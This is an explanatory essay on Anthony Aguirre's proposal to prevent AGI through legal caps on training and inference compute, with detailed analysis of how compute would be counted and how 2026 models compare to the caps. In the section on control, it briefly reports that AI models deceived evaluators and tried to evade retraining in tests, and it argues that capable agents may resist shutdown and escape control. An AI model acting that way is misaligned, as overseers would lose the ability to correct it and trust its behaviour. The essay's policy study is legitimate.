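# "Keep the Future Human": a plan to prevent AGI with compute caps and build tool AI instead

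## The proposal and the ideas behind it

*Keep the Future Human* is a long essay on AI policy that the physicist Anthony Aguirre published in March 2025. He proposes that governments stop the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any human intellectual job without a person in charge, and of the superintelligence he expects to follow soon after. They would do this mainly by legally limiting how much computation companies may use to train and run an AI system. The industry would instead build what he calls Tool AI, systems that extend human abilities and stay under human control because they lack, or have only in reliably limited form, at least one of the properties that together make AGI dangerous.

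Aguirre holds a chair in the physics of information at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and has worked on cosmology, gravitation and statistical mechanics. He helped create Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts about science and technology. He also co-founded and directs the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, AI above all. In March 2023 FLI published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and in 2025 it published a statement on superintelligence.

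Eight months after the open letter, Aguirre (2023) argued in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* that nobody should train neural networks that outperform nearly everyone at a wide range of intellectual tasks. That text has a single "Gate" and one main policy, a limit on computation. He made one notable change when he revised it in 2024. The proposed international agency could now lower the limit to make up for better algorithms, whereas the 2023 version only let the agency raise the limit. The March 2025 essay keeps whole passages of the older text, including the closing comparison with the Neanderthals, but adds legal liability, licensing and a definition of AGI.

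In 2023 Aguirre wanted to stop at about the level of GPT-4. The training cap he proposed in 2025 is roughly a hundred times higher, which again put it just above the largest systems of the day. He had conceded in 2023 that nobody really knows how far AI can advance before people lose control of it. The cap is therefore a precaution chosen with the industry's progress at the time in mind, and he has no measurement that links it to a known point of danger.

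Aguirre writes in the acknowledgments that the essay reflects his own opinions and is not an official FLI position, though he adds that the two are compatible. The 2023 manuscript has the same disclaimer without the remark about compatibility. In practice, the essay has close ties to the institute. His fellow FLI co-founders Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn commented on both manuscripts, and the web edition, *Keep The Future Human*, gives an FLI address for corrections.

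### Training, inference and compute

A system like ChatGPT is built around a model, a neural network made up of a very large collection of numbers that turn an input into an output through long chains of multiplications and additions. Training sets these numbers automatically. A computer feeds the network examples, such as passages of text whose next word it must predict, measures the error, and shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, repeating this an enormous number of times. Inference is running the finished network to get an answer.

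Both stages use computation, or "compute". Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic step on a number of limited precision, and measure a computer's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Aguirre cites an estimate that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For running such a model, he uses leaked figures of about 560 trillion operations per token (a word or piece of a word). At about seven tokens a second, the rate needed to keep pace with human thought, that comes to roughly 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. He notes that this is close to some very rough estimates of the human brain's capacity, and that a machine running at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for thirty years would perform about 10²⁵ operations, the same order as GPT-4's training. These similarities may be a coincidence, and the plan does not depend on them.

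A law could in principle limit what AI systems are able to do, but Aguirre thinks it would be complex to define and carry out. He would rather start with compute, because hardware is much easier to police than software. Programs can be copied for almost nothing, sent across borders instantly and changed quickly. Advanced chips are scarce and expensive, and their supply chain is very narrow: one firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch them, and another, TSMC, manufactures the great majority. Home computers don't offer a way around this, since a top consumer graphics card from 2023 would need about a thousand years to perform 10²⁵ operations. Auditors can also count compute, once there are agreed rules for the tally. By his 2023 figures, models trained on more compute had reliably done better, and the largest training runs had grown a hundred-million-fold in ten years.

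Aguirre acknowledges that compute is only a proxy for capability, and capability only a proxy for risk. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is superhuman at its one task but used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute. A compute cap would leave narrow scientific systems like this alone, which suits his plan. Algorithmic progress, the discovery of methods that reach the same result with less compute, is a bigger problem. He cites a study in which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 every year, and he concedes that if the most capable AI systems follow the same course, any given limit will not stay useful for very long.

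### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre uses the letters of AGI to stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence, and he sees the danger in systems that combine all three, which he calls the triple intersection. A system has strong autonomy if it can, or could easily be made to, carry out tasks of many steps or take complex actions that matter in the real world without significant human oversight. Strong generality means a wide scope, including tasks the system wasn't deliberately trained for, and a real ability to learn new ones. Strong intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks the system does best or, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks.

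His own examples fill in the rest of the diagram:

| Strong in | Example |
|---|---|
| Autonomy only | A bot that bids in auctions |
| Generality only | A small language model |
| Intelligence only | AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program |
| Autonomy and generality | A trustworthy personal assistant of limited ability |
| Autonomy and intelligence | A self-driving car |
| Generality and intelligence | An "oracle" that answers expert questions but cannot act on its own |
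| All three | AGI |

The boundaries are less firm than the table suggests. Aguirre classifies GPT-4, from 2023, as lacking strong intelligence, and o3, a later reasoning model from the same company, as having it. He also admits that pushing hard on any one property tends to raise the others, and that it may be difficult to build a very general and very capable system that can't easily be made autonomous. The oracle's classification is therefore the least secure in the table, because under his definition, an oracle that becomes an agent with a little extra software already had strong autonomy.

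Besides the three properties, Aguirre grades general-purpose systems by level. Human-competitive AI does as well as ordinary people across a wide range of intellectual tasks; he judged in 2023 that GPT-4 and its rivals had already reached this level. Expert-competitive AI performs about as well as specialists. Full AGI can do roughly all human intellectual tasks autonomously, at or above the level of top experts. Superintelligence far exceeds the best experts in every domain, even when they work together. For example, it would be better at theoretical physics than the whole community of theoretical physicists and its institutions. "The Gates" are the thresholds to full AGI and to superintelligence. Human-competitive and expert-competitive systems fall short of them and would remain legal, under rules that tighten as a system gets closer to full AGI.

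### The argument in five steps

The argument begins with a forecast that AGI is near. The chapter summaries of *Keep The Future Human* call the path to it from today's systems "shockingly short and predictable". The evidence is that more compute has continued to produce more capable systems, that researchers have met no major obstacle in combining language with images, planning and software tools, and that AI already helps to write the code and design the chips for the next generation of AI. In 2023 Aguirre also pointed to forecasters on Metaculus, who gave an 80% probability of parity between AI and humans by 2040. The plan's urgency depends on this forecast more than on any other step in the argument. The EU's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to entry into force, and if AGI were several decades away, ordinary lawmaking at that pace could probably keep up.

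The next risk is replacement, because a system that does all intellectual work by itself is necessarily a substitute for the people who now do it. Aguirre says this threatens anyone who works behind a computer, has little in-person contact outside their own organisation and carries no legal responsibility to outsiders. He extends the argument from jobs to surveillance, propaganda, financial markets and war. He considers a risk serious when AGI would allow it on a scale otherwise impossible, somebody stands to gain from it, and no existing institution would effectively prevent it. Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, does little to prevent replacement, because a company that replaces its staff with AI is using the product as its maker intended.

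The third step concerns control and contains two arguments of unequal strength. One concerns AGI at about the human level. Aguirre argues that developers can train a model to say some things and avoid others, but have no method for making it care about what people care about, and that a system that does not care may behave well only for as long as that serves it. Almost any goal also gives a capable agent reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. He adds that existing models have deceived their evaluators and tried to evade retraining in tests arranged to bring out such behaviour. Yet he grants that there is a case for thinking even autonomous expert-level systems manageable, much as the world's many clever and wilful people more or less are.

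His other argument concerns superintelligence, and he makes no such concession there. He asks the reader to imagine a chief executive whose entire staff works a hundred times faster than she does, and then a fern in charge of General Motors. These comparisons rest on a principle from cybernetics, Ashby's law of requisite variety, which says roughly that a controller needs as many ways to act as the thing it controls has ways to vary. Aguirre says that the impossibility of control "approaches a mathematical fact", and explains in a note that he chose "approaches" because the formal results are less thorough and less well vetted than those of pure mathematics.

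The claim that AGI will not stay at the human level for long connects the two arguments. Once AI does the work of AI researchers, it can design its own successor, which can then do the same, and Aguirre sees no barrier at the human level that would stop the process. Here too he grants that people could still curtail it if AGI were centralised in the hands of parties under no pressure to race. A reader who thinks that arrangement is achievable, or who expects self-improvement to be slow, can accept most of what he says about superintelligence and still doubt that AGI itself must be stopped.

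The fourth step is meant to rule out that possibility. Companies are racing one another, and so, to a lesser degree, are the United States and China. People who propose caution are told that a rival will then pull ahead, and hurrying leaves developers less time for the careful work that control would require. Aguirre sees four ways for such a race to end: agreement or outside force stops it, one party wins and shuts down the rest, the racers destroy each other's capacity to compete, or several of them reach superintelligence at about the same time. He considers only the first acceptable.

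The fifth step of the argument is that governments should therefore step in. No company can realistically stop alone, and a ban in one country would send the work to another, so states have to restrain their own companies and then agree with each other to hold back too. Aguirre thinks this is feasible because only one known method produces powerful general AI, and it is extremely expensive. He argues for waiting because an AGI built too early could not be taken back, while humanity can still build one later, once someone can guarantee that it is safe. The ban would therefore be indefinite but not permanent, and he acknowledges that it would slow progress against disease and ageing.

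### What the plan would forbid and what it would manage

Aguirre separates developments that states must prevent or prohibit from those that they must manage. The clearest case for prohibition is a runaway to superintelligence, and it calls for crisp definitions, practical enforcement and international agreement. Powerful general systems of the kind that already exist need management, which tolerates grey areas but requires strong institutions, and individual countries can do much of that for themselves. He proposes four measures:

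- Compute accounting would oblige developers of large systems to report to a regulator, under a common technical standard, how much computation they use to train and run their models.
- Compute caps would set hard legal limits on the total computation behind any AI output and on the speed at which a system runs, with controls in the chips to back them up.
- Liability would make the developers and operators of systems strong in all three properties answer for harm without proof of fault, unless they can show that a system is weak, narrow, passive, small or demonstrably safe.
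- Tiered regulation would require licences on terms that get stricter with a system's autonomy, generality and intelligence, from nothing at all at the bottom to safety guarantees before development at the top.

The plan uses compute caps to prohibit systems, and mostly liability and licensing to manage the rest. Aguirre describes the package as a way to maintain a prohibition on full AGI as well as on superintelligence, but his licensing tiers forbid outright only the systems that exceed a cap. A developer whose system was strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence but stayed under both caps could still apply for a licence, with a safety plan approved in advance and a safety case guaranteeing that the risk of major harm is bounded. Aguirre expects that hardly anyone could meet those terms, and hopes that the threat of liability will persuade companies not to try until they can make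 such a system trustworthy. For AGI below the caps, the Gate is therefore a very demanding licence requirement, and its strength depends on the regulator who reviews applications.

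## Counting the computation behind an AI output

The caps, the top licensing tier and one of the exemptions from strict liability all depend on knowing how much computation a system has used. Most figures for today's models cover only training the model itself. Aguirre wants a much wider count, and the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human* include his example of how to calculate it.

### Tracing an output back to its sources

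The "compute causal graph" of an AI output, such as one answer from a chatbot, is the set of all digital computations whose results, had they been different, could have changed that output. It includes the computation used to write the answer, train the model, and prepare the training data and the input. It also includes any other earlier computation that could physically have affected the output, unless there is a clear reason to think it made no difference.

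Aguirre defines three quantities from this graph. Training compute is the total computation used to produce a neural network, including data preparation and fine-tuning (shorter extra training that adapts a finished model). Output compute is the total computation behind one output, including the training compute of every network that contributed. The inference compute rate is how fast output compute grows while a system runs. If two successive outputs have output compute C₁ and C₂, and t is the time between them, the rate is (C₂ − C₁)/t.

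For a model running steadily, Aguirre approximates the rate as the total speed of the cluster of connected chips that runs it. That works for one long task but not for a service with many users. If a cluster running at 10²⁰ FLOP/s divides its time evenly among 10,000 unrelated conversations, each conversation gets only 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. A regulator using the approximation would overstate the speed behind each answer by a factor of 10,000.

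The count is also recursive, since training data and inputs may come from other AI models. The graph then includes the training of those models, the training of the models that supplied their data, and so on. This matters most for distillation, where developers train a "student" model to imitate a "teacher", usually a larger one. The student's training compute then includes the teacher's. Since the graph is a set, each computation should count only once, even if it affects the output by several routes. For example, if a teacher both wrote the student's training data and graded its answers, its training compute would be added once.

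The recursion stops wherever a person "has provided a significant change to the input". If a journalist thoroughly rewrites a chatbot's draft and a company later trains a model on the article, the chatbot's training presumably isn't counted. The count also excludes trial models that developers train and then discard on human judgment. This second exclusion doesn't follow from the definition, because a better trial would have replaced the model they kept and changed the output. Aguirre in effect treats a human decision as a break in the chain of computation. If a search program chose the model instead, all the trials would presumably count, so a company's totals would rise if it handed its experiments over to AI.

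### An example with a teacher and a student

Suppose a company uses 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a teacher model and another 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to have it write training text, called synthetic data, for a student model. The company then uses 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the student's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It uses another 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for reinforcement learning, which rewards the student's successful attempts at tasks. A report would usually include only the student's two stages, which total 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Aguirre also counts the teacher's training and the synthetic data, for a total of 9.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, just under his cap of 10²⁷.

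Suppose the student runs as an agent at 10²⁰ FLOP/s, the highest speed the plan allows. Each output feeds into the next, and no person contributes significantly. The agent can use another 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP before the computation behind its outputs passes 10²⁷ FLOP. At this speed, that takes 500,000 seconds, or about 5.8 days.

Whether anything happens at that point depends on which part of *Keep the Future Human* one follows. The main text puts the 10²⁷ limit on "the total compute going into any AI model output", but the sample implementation and the table of licensing tiers in the appendixes apply the same number to training.

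If the cap is on output compute, the agent's next output after 5.8 days would be illegal. The operator would have to bring in a person who contributed significantly enough to cut the chain. The total would then fall back to 9.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the 5.8 days would start again. The cap would therefore also limit how long a system may work by itself, and the limit would be tighter for models trained with more compute. A model trained with only 10²⁶ FLOP could run for about 104 days at the same speed. Someone would have to keep the running total across every session and every file the agent uses, since notes it wrote last week would carry their compute into this week's work.

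If the cap is on training compute, the student may run indefinitely, and in a year at full speed it would perform about 3.2 × 10²⁷ operations, over three times its training limit. This version is much easier to inspect, because each model's total changes only when somebody trains it further. But if a system learns by saving notes to a file, without changing its weights, that learning wouldn't count toward the cap. The output version fits Aguirre's worry about autonomy better. He doesn't reconcile the two versions, and lawmakers would have to choose one.

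### What developers would report, and when

Aguirre asks standards organisations, first the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and then international bodies, to turn such a tally into a detailed technical standard. Developers would report the FLOP used to train and operate every model above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, each a hundredth of the corresponding cap. At first they would submit well-documented, good-faith estimates every quarter. Requirements would then rise in steps until each output carried a cryptographically attested record of its total FLOP and FLOP/s, signed so that it is very hard to forge. He also wants estimates of the extra energy and money needed to produce each output.

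He estimates that 10¹⁸ FLOP/s is roughly the speed of a thousand Nvidia H100 chips doing inference, or a hundred of the newer B200s, worth about $5 million. A cluster of that speed would take about four months to perform 10²⁵ operations. The reporting duty would therefore apply well beyond the handful of frontier companies, but not to people with only a few graphics cards.

### How the industry and the EU count now

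Aguirre notes that industry guidelines already exist, but that they allow more approximation and include less compute than his. These guidelines are in *Measuring Training Compute*, from the Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of AI companies. The Forum recommends leaving out discarded versions and recomputation, where a chip repeats a calculation to avoid storing the result. It accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5%. It treats models that work together as a single model only if developers trained them together at least in part. The guidance has no rule on teachers or synthetic data, so a developer who followed it would probably report 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the student above.

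The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has capabilities that bring extra duties, such as safety evaluations and incident reports. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two ways to estimate the figure. One multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they achieved. The other uses the model's design and, for many large language models, simplifies to C ≈ 6 × P × D, where C is the training computation in FLOP, P the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and D the number of training tokens. By this formula, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

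The Commission generally wants developers to count all the computation that contributed to a model's capabilities. If a company generates a hundred synthetic samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the computation for all hundred, unless the data are publicly accessible. But developers may leave out the training of a parent model used in distillation. They may also leave out the training of reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning, and experiments whose only benefit was what people learned from them.

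| | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's own training | Included | Included | Included |
| Generating the synthetic data | No rule | Included unless public | Included |
| Teacher's training | No rule | Left out | Included |
| Discarded trial models | Left out | Left out if only people learned from them | Left out if people rejected them |
| Total in the example | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5.5 × 10²⁶ | 9.5 × 10²⁶ |

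The Commission also accepts any estimate that a developer judges accurate to within 30%. This margin and the examples of what to leave out appeared only in the final version, according to *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final texts by the law firm Orrick. The margin is reasonable for a threshold that triggers paperwork and extra scrutiny, but it would be awkward for a hard cap. Under a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, for example, a model reported at 8 × 10²⁶ could have used 1.04 × 10²⁷ and exceeded the limit.

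There is decent evidence that narrower counts leave out important computation. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, which the research group's staff wrote with policy writers from Google DeepMind, gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled language model. It kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the computation used to train the teacher, so counting only the student's training would miss most of the computation behind it. For Microsoft's phi-4, making the synthetic data took about a quarter as much computation as pretraining, though Epoch AI calls this a relatively extreme case. Epoch AI's own estimates of training compute exclude such uses, so they aren't directly comparable with Aguirre's cap.

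A full count also distorts the total, because it adds all of the teacher's training compute to every student model, however little the student learned. The liability scheme exempts developers of small systems from strict liability if their compute is at least ten times below the caps, which means at most 10²⁶ FLOP for training. No student of the teacher in the example could qualify, even one small enough to run on a phone, so its developer would have to rely on one of the other exemptions.

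*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, proposes counting a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Its test case is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program that learned Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, while learning from the move took about 10¹¹, so counting only the learning steps would miss over 99% of the computation. The study would exclude the computation used to generate synthetic data that another company could reuse, partly because nobody can say how much of a teacher model's training ends up as ability in the student model.

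### What counts as significant human input

Aguirre doesn't define "significant", although the output version of the cap depends mostly on what the word means. If a one-line instruction is enough to cut the chain, the operator of the agent in the example could hire somebody to type one every five days. If the person must change the material so thoroughly that the AI's contribution no longer matters, human editing would hardly ever cut the chain for a document written with AI help. The causal definition doesn't settle this, because a draft still influences the text after an editor has worked on it. The cut-off is a convention about when people have taken over responsibility, and a standards body would have to write it almost from scratch.

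Training data from the web raises the same difficulty on a larger scale, because much of the text there now comes from chatbots, often with no real editing. Read literally, the definition adds the training compute of every chatbot whose unedited text is in the data, so three chatbots at 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP each would already exceed the cap. The European Commission avoids this by exempting publicly accessible synthetic data, reasoning that developers may be unable to tell it from other public data. A company can exploit this exemption by publishing its teacher model's data before training on them, which in the example lowers the Commission's total from 5.5 × 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Publication wouldn't change the total under Aguirre's definition, but nobody could calculate that total for a model trained on the open web. He would probably need to set a minimum share of the data below which AI-written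 text doesn't count.

### Number precision

Computers can store numbers with more or fewer bits, and chips work faster with fewer. Halving the bits typically doubles the operations per second, according to Erben and colleagues, and for the same number of operations, a model trained at 32 bits does only marginally better than one trained at 16. Both the Frontier Model Forum and the Commission therefore count every operation the same, however many bits it uses. This seems sensible for a training total.

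Counting operations without fixing their precision works less well for a limit on speed, because a chip's speed depends on the precision. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16 bits, which matches Aguirre's figure of a thousand H100s for 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. His figure of a hundred B200s implies 10¹⁶ each. A tenfold gain in one chip generation is too large for a comparison at the same precision, so he probably used a low-precision figure for the newer chip. At 8 bits, about five hundred H100s would reach the reporting threshold. His definitions allow for "FLOP or other units" and don't fix a precision.

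More radical methods could weaken any rule of this kind. One design, BitNet, replaces most of the multiplications with binary operations and additions. Erben and colleagues estimate from its energy use that the factor of 6 in the usual formula could drop to about 0.16 for large models. If regulators accepted that discount and the method worked at frontier scale, a developer could do roughly 38 times as much training under the same cap.

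### Borrowed and hidden compute

A developer can also use computation it cannot count. Microsoft, for example, used text written by GPT-4o, a stronger model from OpenAI, to train phi-4. A company that pays for access to another firm's model usually doesn't know how much computation went into training it or how much each answer requires, and Erben and colleagues treat this as a practical limit on what any rule can include. Even an honest developer would have to guess these figures until the last phase of Aguirre's plan, when each output would in principle come with its own total and the buyer could add the totals up.

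Dishonest developers could under-report a run, not declare it, or split it among several cloud companies so that none sees the whole. Regulators can compare the hardware-based and design-based estimates, but the two may differ by a factor of two even when the developer is honest. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a gap of more than ten times as evidence of non-compliance. That threshold is much too coarse for a cap that the largest models are meant to approach. Cloud companies' billing records would be better evidence, but about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, largely beyond the reach of its regulators.

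According to *FLOP Around and Find Out*, a post on measuring training runs from the outside, today's legal thresholds depend entirely on developers' own reports, and a treaty between rival states couldn't assume that everyone complies. Meters on the chips would help check compliance, but they would help much less with tracing the earlier models that contributed to a new one. In the example, a meter on the chips that trained the student would record 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An inspector would learn of the other 4.5 × 10²⁶ only if the synthetic data came with a trustworthy record of the model that generated it.

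## The two caps and what they would allow

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre wants governments to cap the total computation behind any AI output at 10²⁷ FLOP and the speed at which an AI system runs at 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The first cap is meant to keep AI from becoming too powerful, and the second to keep it from operating too quickly. He expects a superintelligence to surpass people partly because it could run hundreds of times faster than a person and its copies could form groups more effective than any human organisation.

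In *How to not build AGI*, the essay's policy chapter, Aguirre says the two caps can probably prevent a runaway to superintelligence but might still allow some dangerous systems. He thinks they are unlikely to stop an AGI powerful enough to disrupt society unless the limits are quite low. He adds that a number larger or smaller than 10²⁷ might be justified once researchers better understand how capability grows with compute.

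### The caps as machines

In a note, Aguirre suggests 16-bit operations as the standard unit. At that precision, 10²⁰ FLOP/s is roughly the combined speed of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At full speed, those chips would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. A real training run would take longer, because chips spend some time waiting for data.

Data centres have since exceeded the speed cap. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the largest known site is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with a capacity of about 1.5 million H100s. That is fifteen times the cap, and enough to perform 10²⁷ operations in about eight days. Meta's planned Hyperion site should reach 3.7 million H100s by January 2028.

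Neither cap would stop a company from owning such a site. The speed limit applies to the outputs of a running system, so a developer could train a model as fast as its hardware allowed. It could also run fifteen separate systems at once, each at 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The caps limit how large and fast any one system can be, but they don't limit the total amount of AI in the world.

### How many copies fit under the speed limit

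How much a system can do at 10²⁰ FLOP/s depends on how much computation its thinking takes, and Aguirre's figures for that vary enormously between models. He estimates that a model like GPT-4 needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to produce text at the speed of human thought, and he cites an Nvidia brochure that implies as little as 3 × 10¹⁴ for a comparable model, Meta's Llama 405B. For o3, an OpenAI model that works through long chains of reasoning before it answers, he puts the figure for matching human speed at about 10²⁰ FLOP/s. This assumes that o3 used 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP on each puzzle in ARC-AGI, a test of abstract visual reasoning, and that a competent person solves one in 10 to 100 seconds.

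| System | FLOP/s to match human speed | Copies under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 405B, by Nvidia's figures | 3 × 10¹⁴ | About 330,000 |
| GPT-4 | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| o3 on ARC-AGI puzzles | About 10²⁰ | About 1 |

Even the last row is only a midpoint, because the ranges given for o3 run from ten copies to a single copy working at a tenth of human speed. "Keep the Future Human" says that reasoning of this kind needs hundreds or thousands of times more speed, but its own numbers give a factor of ten thousand to a hundred thousand.

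The same legal limit on FLOP/s could therefore hold a system to the work of one person or permit the work of a large corporation's entire staff, depending on how much computation AGI needs per thought. If it needs as much as o3 did on these puzzles, the speed cap is very strict, and may by itself make an AGI useless for replacing workers. If it needs as little as GPT-4, the cap would allow a workforce of AGIs big enough to alarm Aguirre.

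A developer couldn't use the whole allowance to make one copy think faster, because a copy's speed depends on how quickly chips can read their own memory. Most of the allowance would go to running more copies. Vladimir Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026) calculates how large AI models can get while still writing about 60 to 80 tokens a second, roughly ten times the seven tokens a second that Aguirre takes as the pace of human thought.

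Copies count together only if they use each other's results. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's September 2026 flagship handles a hard task, a lead agent proposes an approach and directs independent subagents, which test alternatives in parallel. The causal graph of the final answer includes all of that work, so the limit would apply to all the agents together.

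The definition works badly when separate systems occasionally exchange results. Suppose system A runs at the cap for a day and sends its conclusions to system B, which replies one second after reading them. The compute counted toward B's output jumps by A's whole day of work, about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so for that second B's measured speed is 86,000 times the limit. Averaged over the day, the pair runs at roughly the limit, which is a fair measure. A workable rule would need to specify the averaging period.

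The speed limit also allows more as models need less computation to run. Epoch AI finds that the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Prices reflect profit margins and cheaper chips as well as computation. But chips have improved by only about 1.5 times in performance per dollar each year, so even a 9-fold fall in price leaves a factor of about six that cheaper chips don't explain. If all of that came from saved computation, a limit that allowed one copy of o3 in March 2025 would allow about 23 by December 2026.

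FLOP/s also omits things that matter for agents, such as memory and the connections between chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports an index that includes them. By that measure, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each nominal FLOP/s could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before, and a cap written in FLOP/s would have permitted that gain.

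### Whether anyone has passed 10²⁷ FLOP

No model that existed when Aguirre proposed the training cap would have exceeded it. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025, took about 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, just under half the limit. Its successor, Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶, and in July 2026 Epoch AI still described it as the largest known training run.

No 2026 model is publicly known to have passed 10²⁷ FLOP, though at least one probably has. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) is a forecasting question about whether anyone will do so before June 2027. It will be settled by a developer's own statement or, failing that, by Epoch AI's estimate. That is a sensible standard for what counts as known, and the evidence for 2026 models, which consists of hardware reports and inference, falls short of it.

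The best-documented case is GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI developed it on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’*, and Infobae reports that training took 90 to 120 days but gives no source. If the chips were H100s, they would have performed between 8 × 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP at full speed, and somewhat less in practice. If they were B200s, the next generation, which is about two and a half times as fast at 16 bits, they would have performed 1.9 to 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP at full speed, and would have passed the 10²⁷ cap if they averaged about half that speed or a little less. These reports can't settle whether the run passed the cap, but they show that 10²⁷ FLOP is now about the size of an ordinary flagship run.

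Nesov estimates about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the pretraining of the largest model of 2026, "probably" Anthropic's Mythos 5 and possibly OpenAI's GPT-5.5 too. The figure is his inference and comes from neither company. It is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5-fold a year (range 4 to 6) since 2020. Extending that trend from Grok 4 in mid-2025 gives 10²⁷ FLOP around the end of 2025 and about 5 × 10²⁷ by the end of 2026.

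The trend is less regular than it looks, however. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to OpenAI's decision to expand post-training, the stage after pretraining, on a smaller model. When developers don't publish details, Epoch AI often estimates compute from a model's test scores, and in checks against known cases these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size could make a model at half the cap appear to exceed it.

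Aguirre's tally counts more computation, so it would also reach 10²⁷ sooner than any of these figures. Epoch AI's totals, for example, leave out fine-tuning, which its researchers record separately, according to *Estimation*. By Aguirre's count, it would be surprising if no 2026 flagship exceeded the limit.

### What a cap does to models already above it

Aguirre designed the cap to sit above every existing model, so that a company could comply just by not starting a larger run. In his example of how to introduce it, the US government asks companies to stop "any new AI training runs" that might exceed the limit, which leaves existing models alone. But his licensing table also prohibits deploying any model above the cap until governments agree internationally to lift it. In March 2025 this difference had no practical effect, because no such model existed. A government adopting the plan in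 late 2026 would probably have to choose between leaving existing models alone and prohibiting the deployment of those above the cap.

If the government exempted existing models, the companies that had moved fastest would keep products that nobody else could legally match. And because the recursive tally counts a teacher's training towards every student, the owner of an exempt model couldn't legally use it to train even a tiny successor unless the exemption covered descendants too, which would create a permanent loophole in the cap. If the government instead banned deployment, it would take away systems that customers already depend on. Aguirre warns that a deployed system is exceedingly hard to roll back, and that a costly new system creates enormous pressure to use it and a temptation to leak or steal it.

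A government could also raise the cap to a little above the new frontier. That would follow the reasoning behind the original cap, but it would accept the growth that the cap was meant to prevent. It would also break Aguirre's rule that the proposed international agency may raise the limit only when it judges this safe, for example because developers can offer provable safety guarantees.

Every option gets harder with delay. Nesov expects pretraining runs of about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028 and 2.2 × 10²⁹ in 2031, 20 and 220 times the cap. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above the lower threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. These models would be too large for the plan's exemption for small systems, and many would be close enough to the cap for disputes over counting compute to matter.

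### How better algorithms wear the cap down

Even if nobody exceeded 10²⁷ FLOP, algorithmic progress would bring more capable systems under the cap every year. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor r each year, a capability that needed 10²⁷ FLOP in March 2025 needs 10²⁷/rᵗ after t years. By December 2026, 1.75 years later, it would need 10²⁷/r¹·⁷⁵.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Total fall by December 2026 | Compute then needed for the same capability | When 10²⁶ FLOP is enough |
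|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 5-fold | 2 × 10²⁶ | September 2027 |
| 3-fold | 7-fold | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | April 2027 |
| 6-fold | 23-fold | 4.3 × 10²⁵ | June 2026 |

Aguirre cites the 2.5-fold rate for image recognition. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) uses an estimate of about 3-fold for language models, from Ho and colleagues (2024). The 6-fold rate is twice that, to show the effect of faster progress, and may be realistic. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reports a steep acceleration in the company's pretraining results in 2026. He attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, so only part of it is algorithmic. But he also thinks AI could lead to a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. Better post-training and reasoning methods add further gains to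 all these rates.

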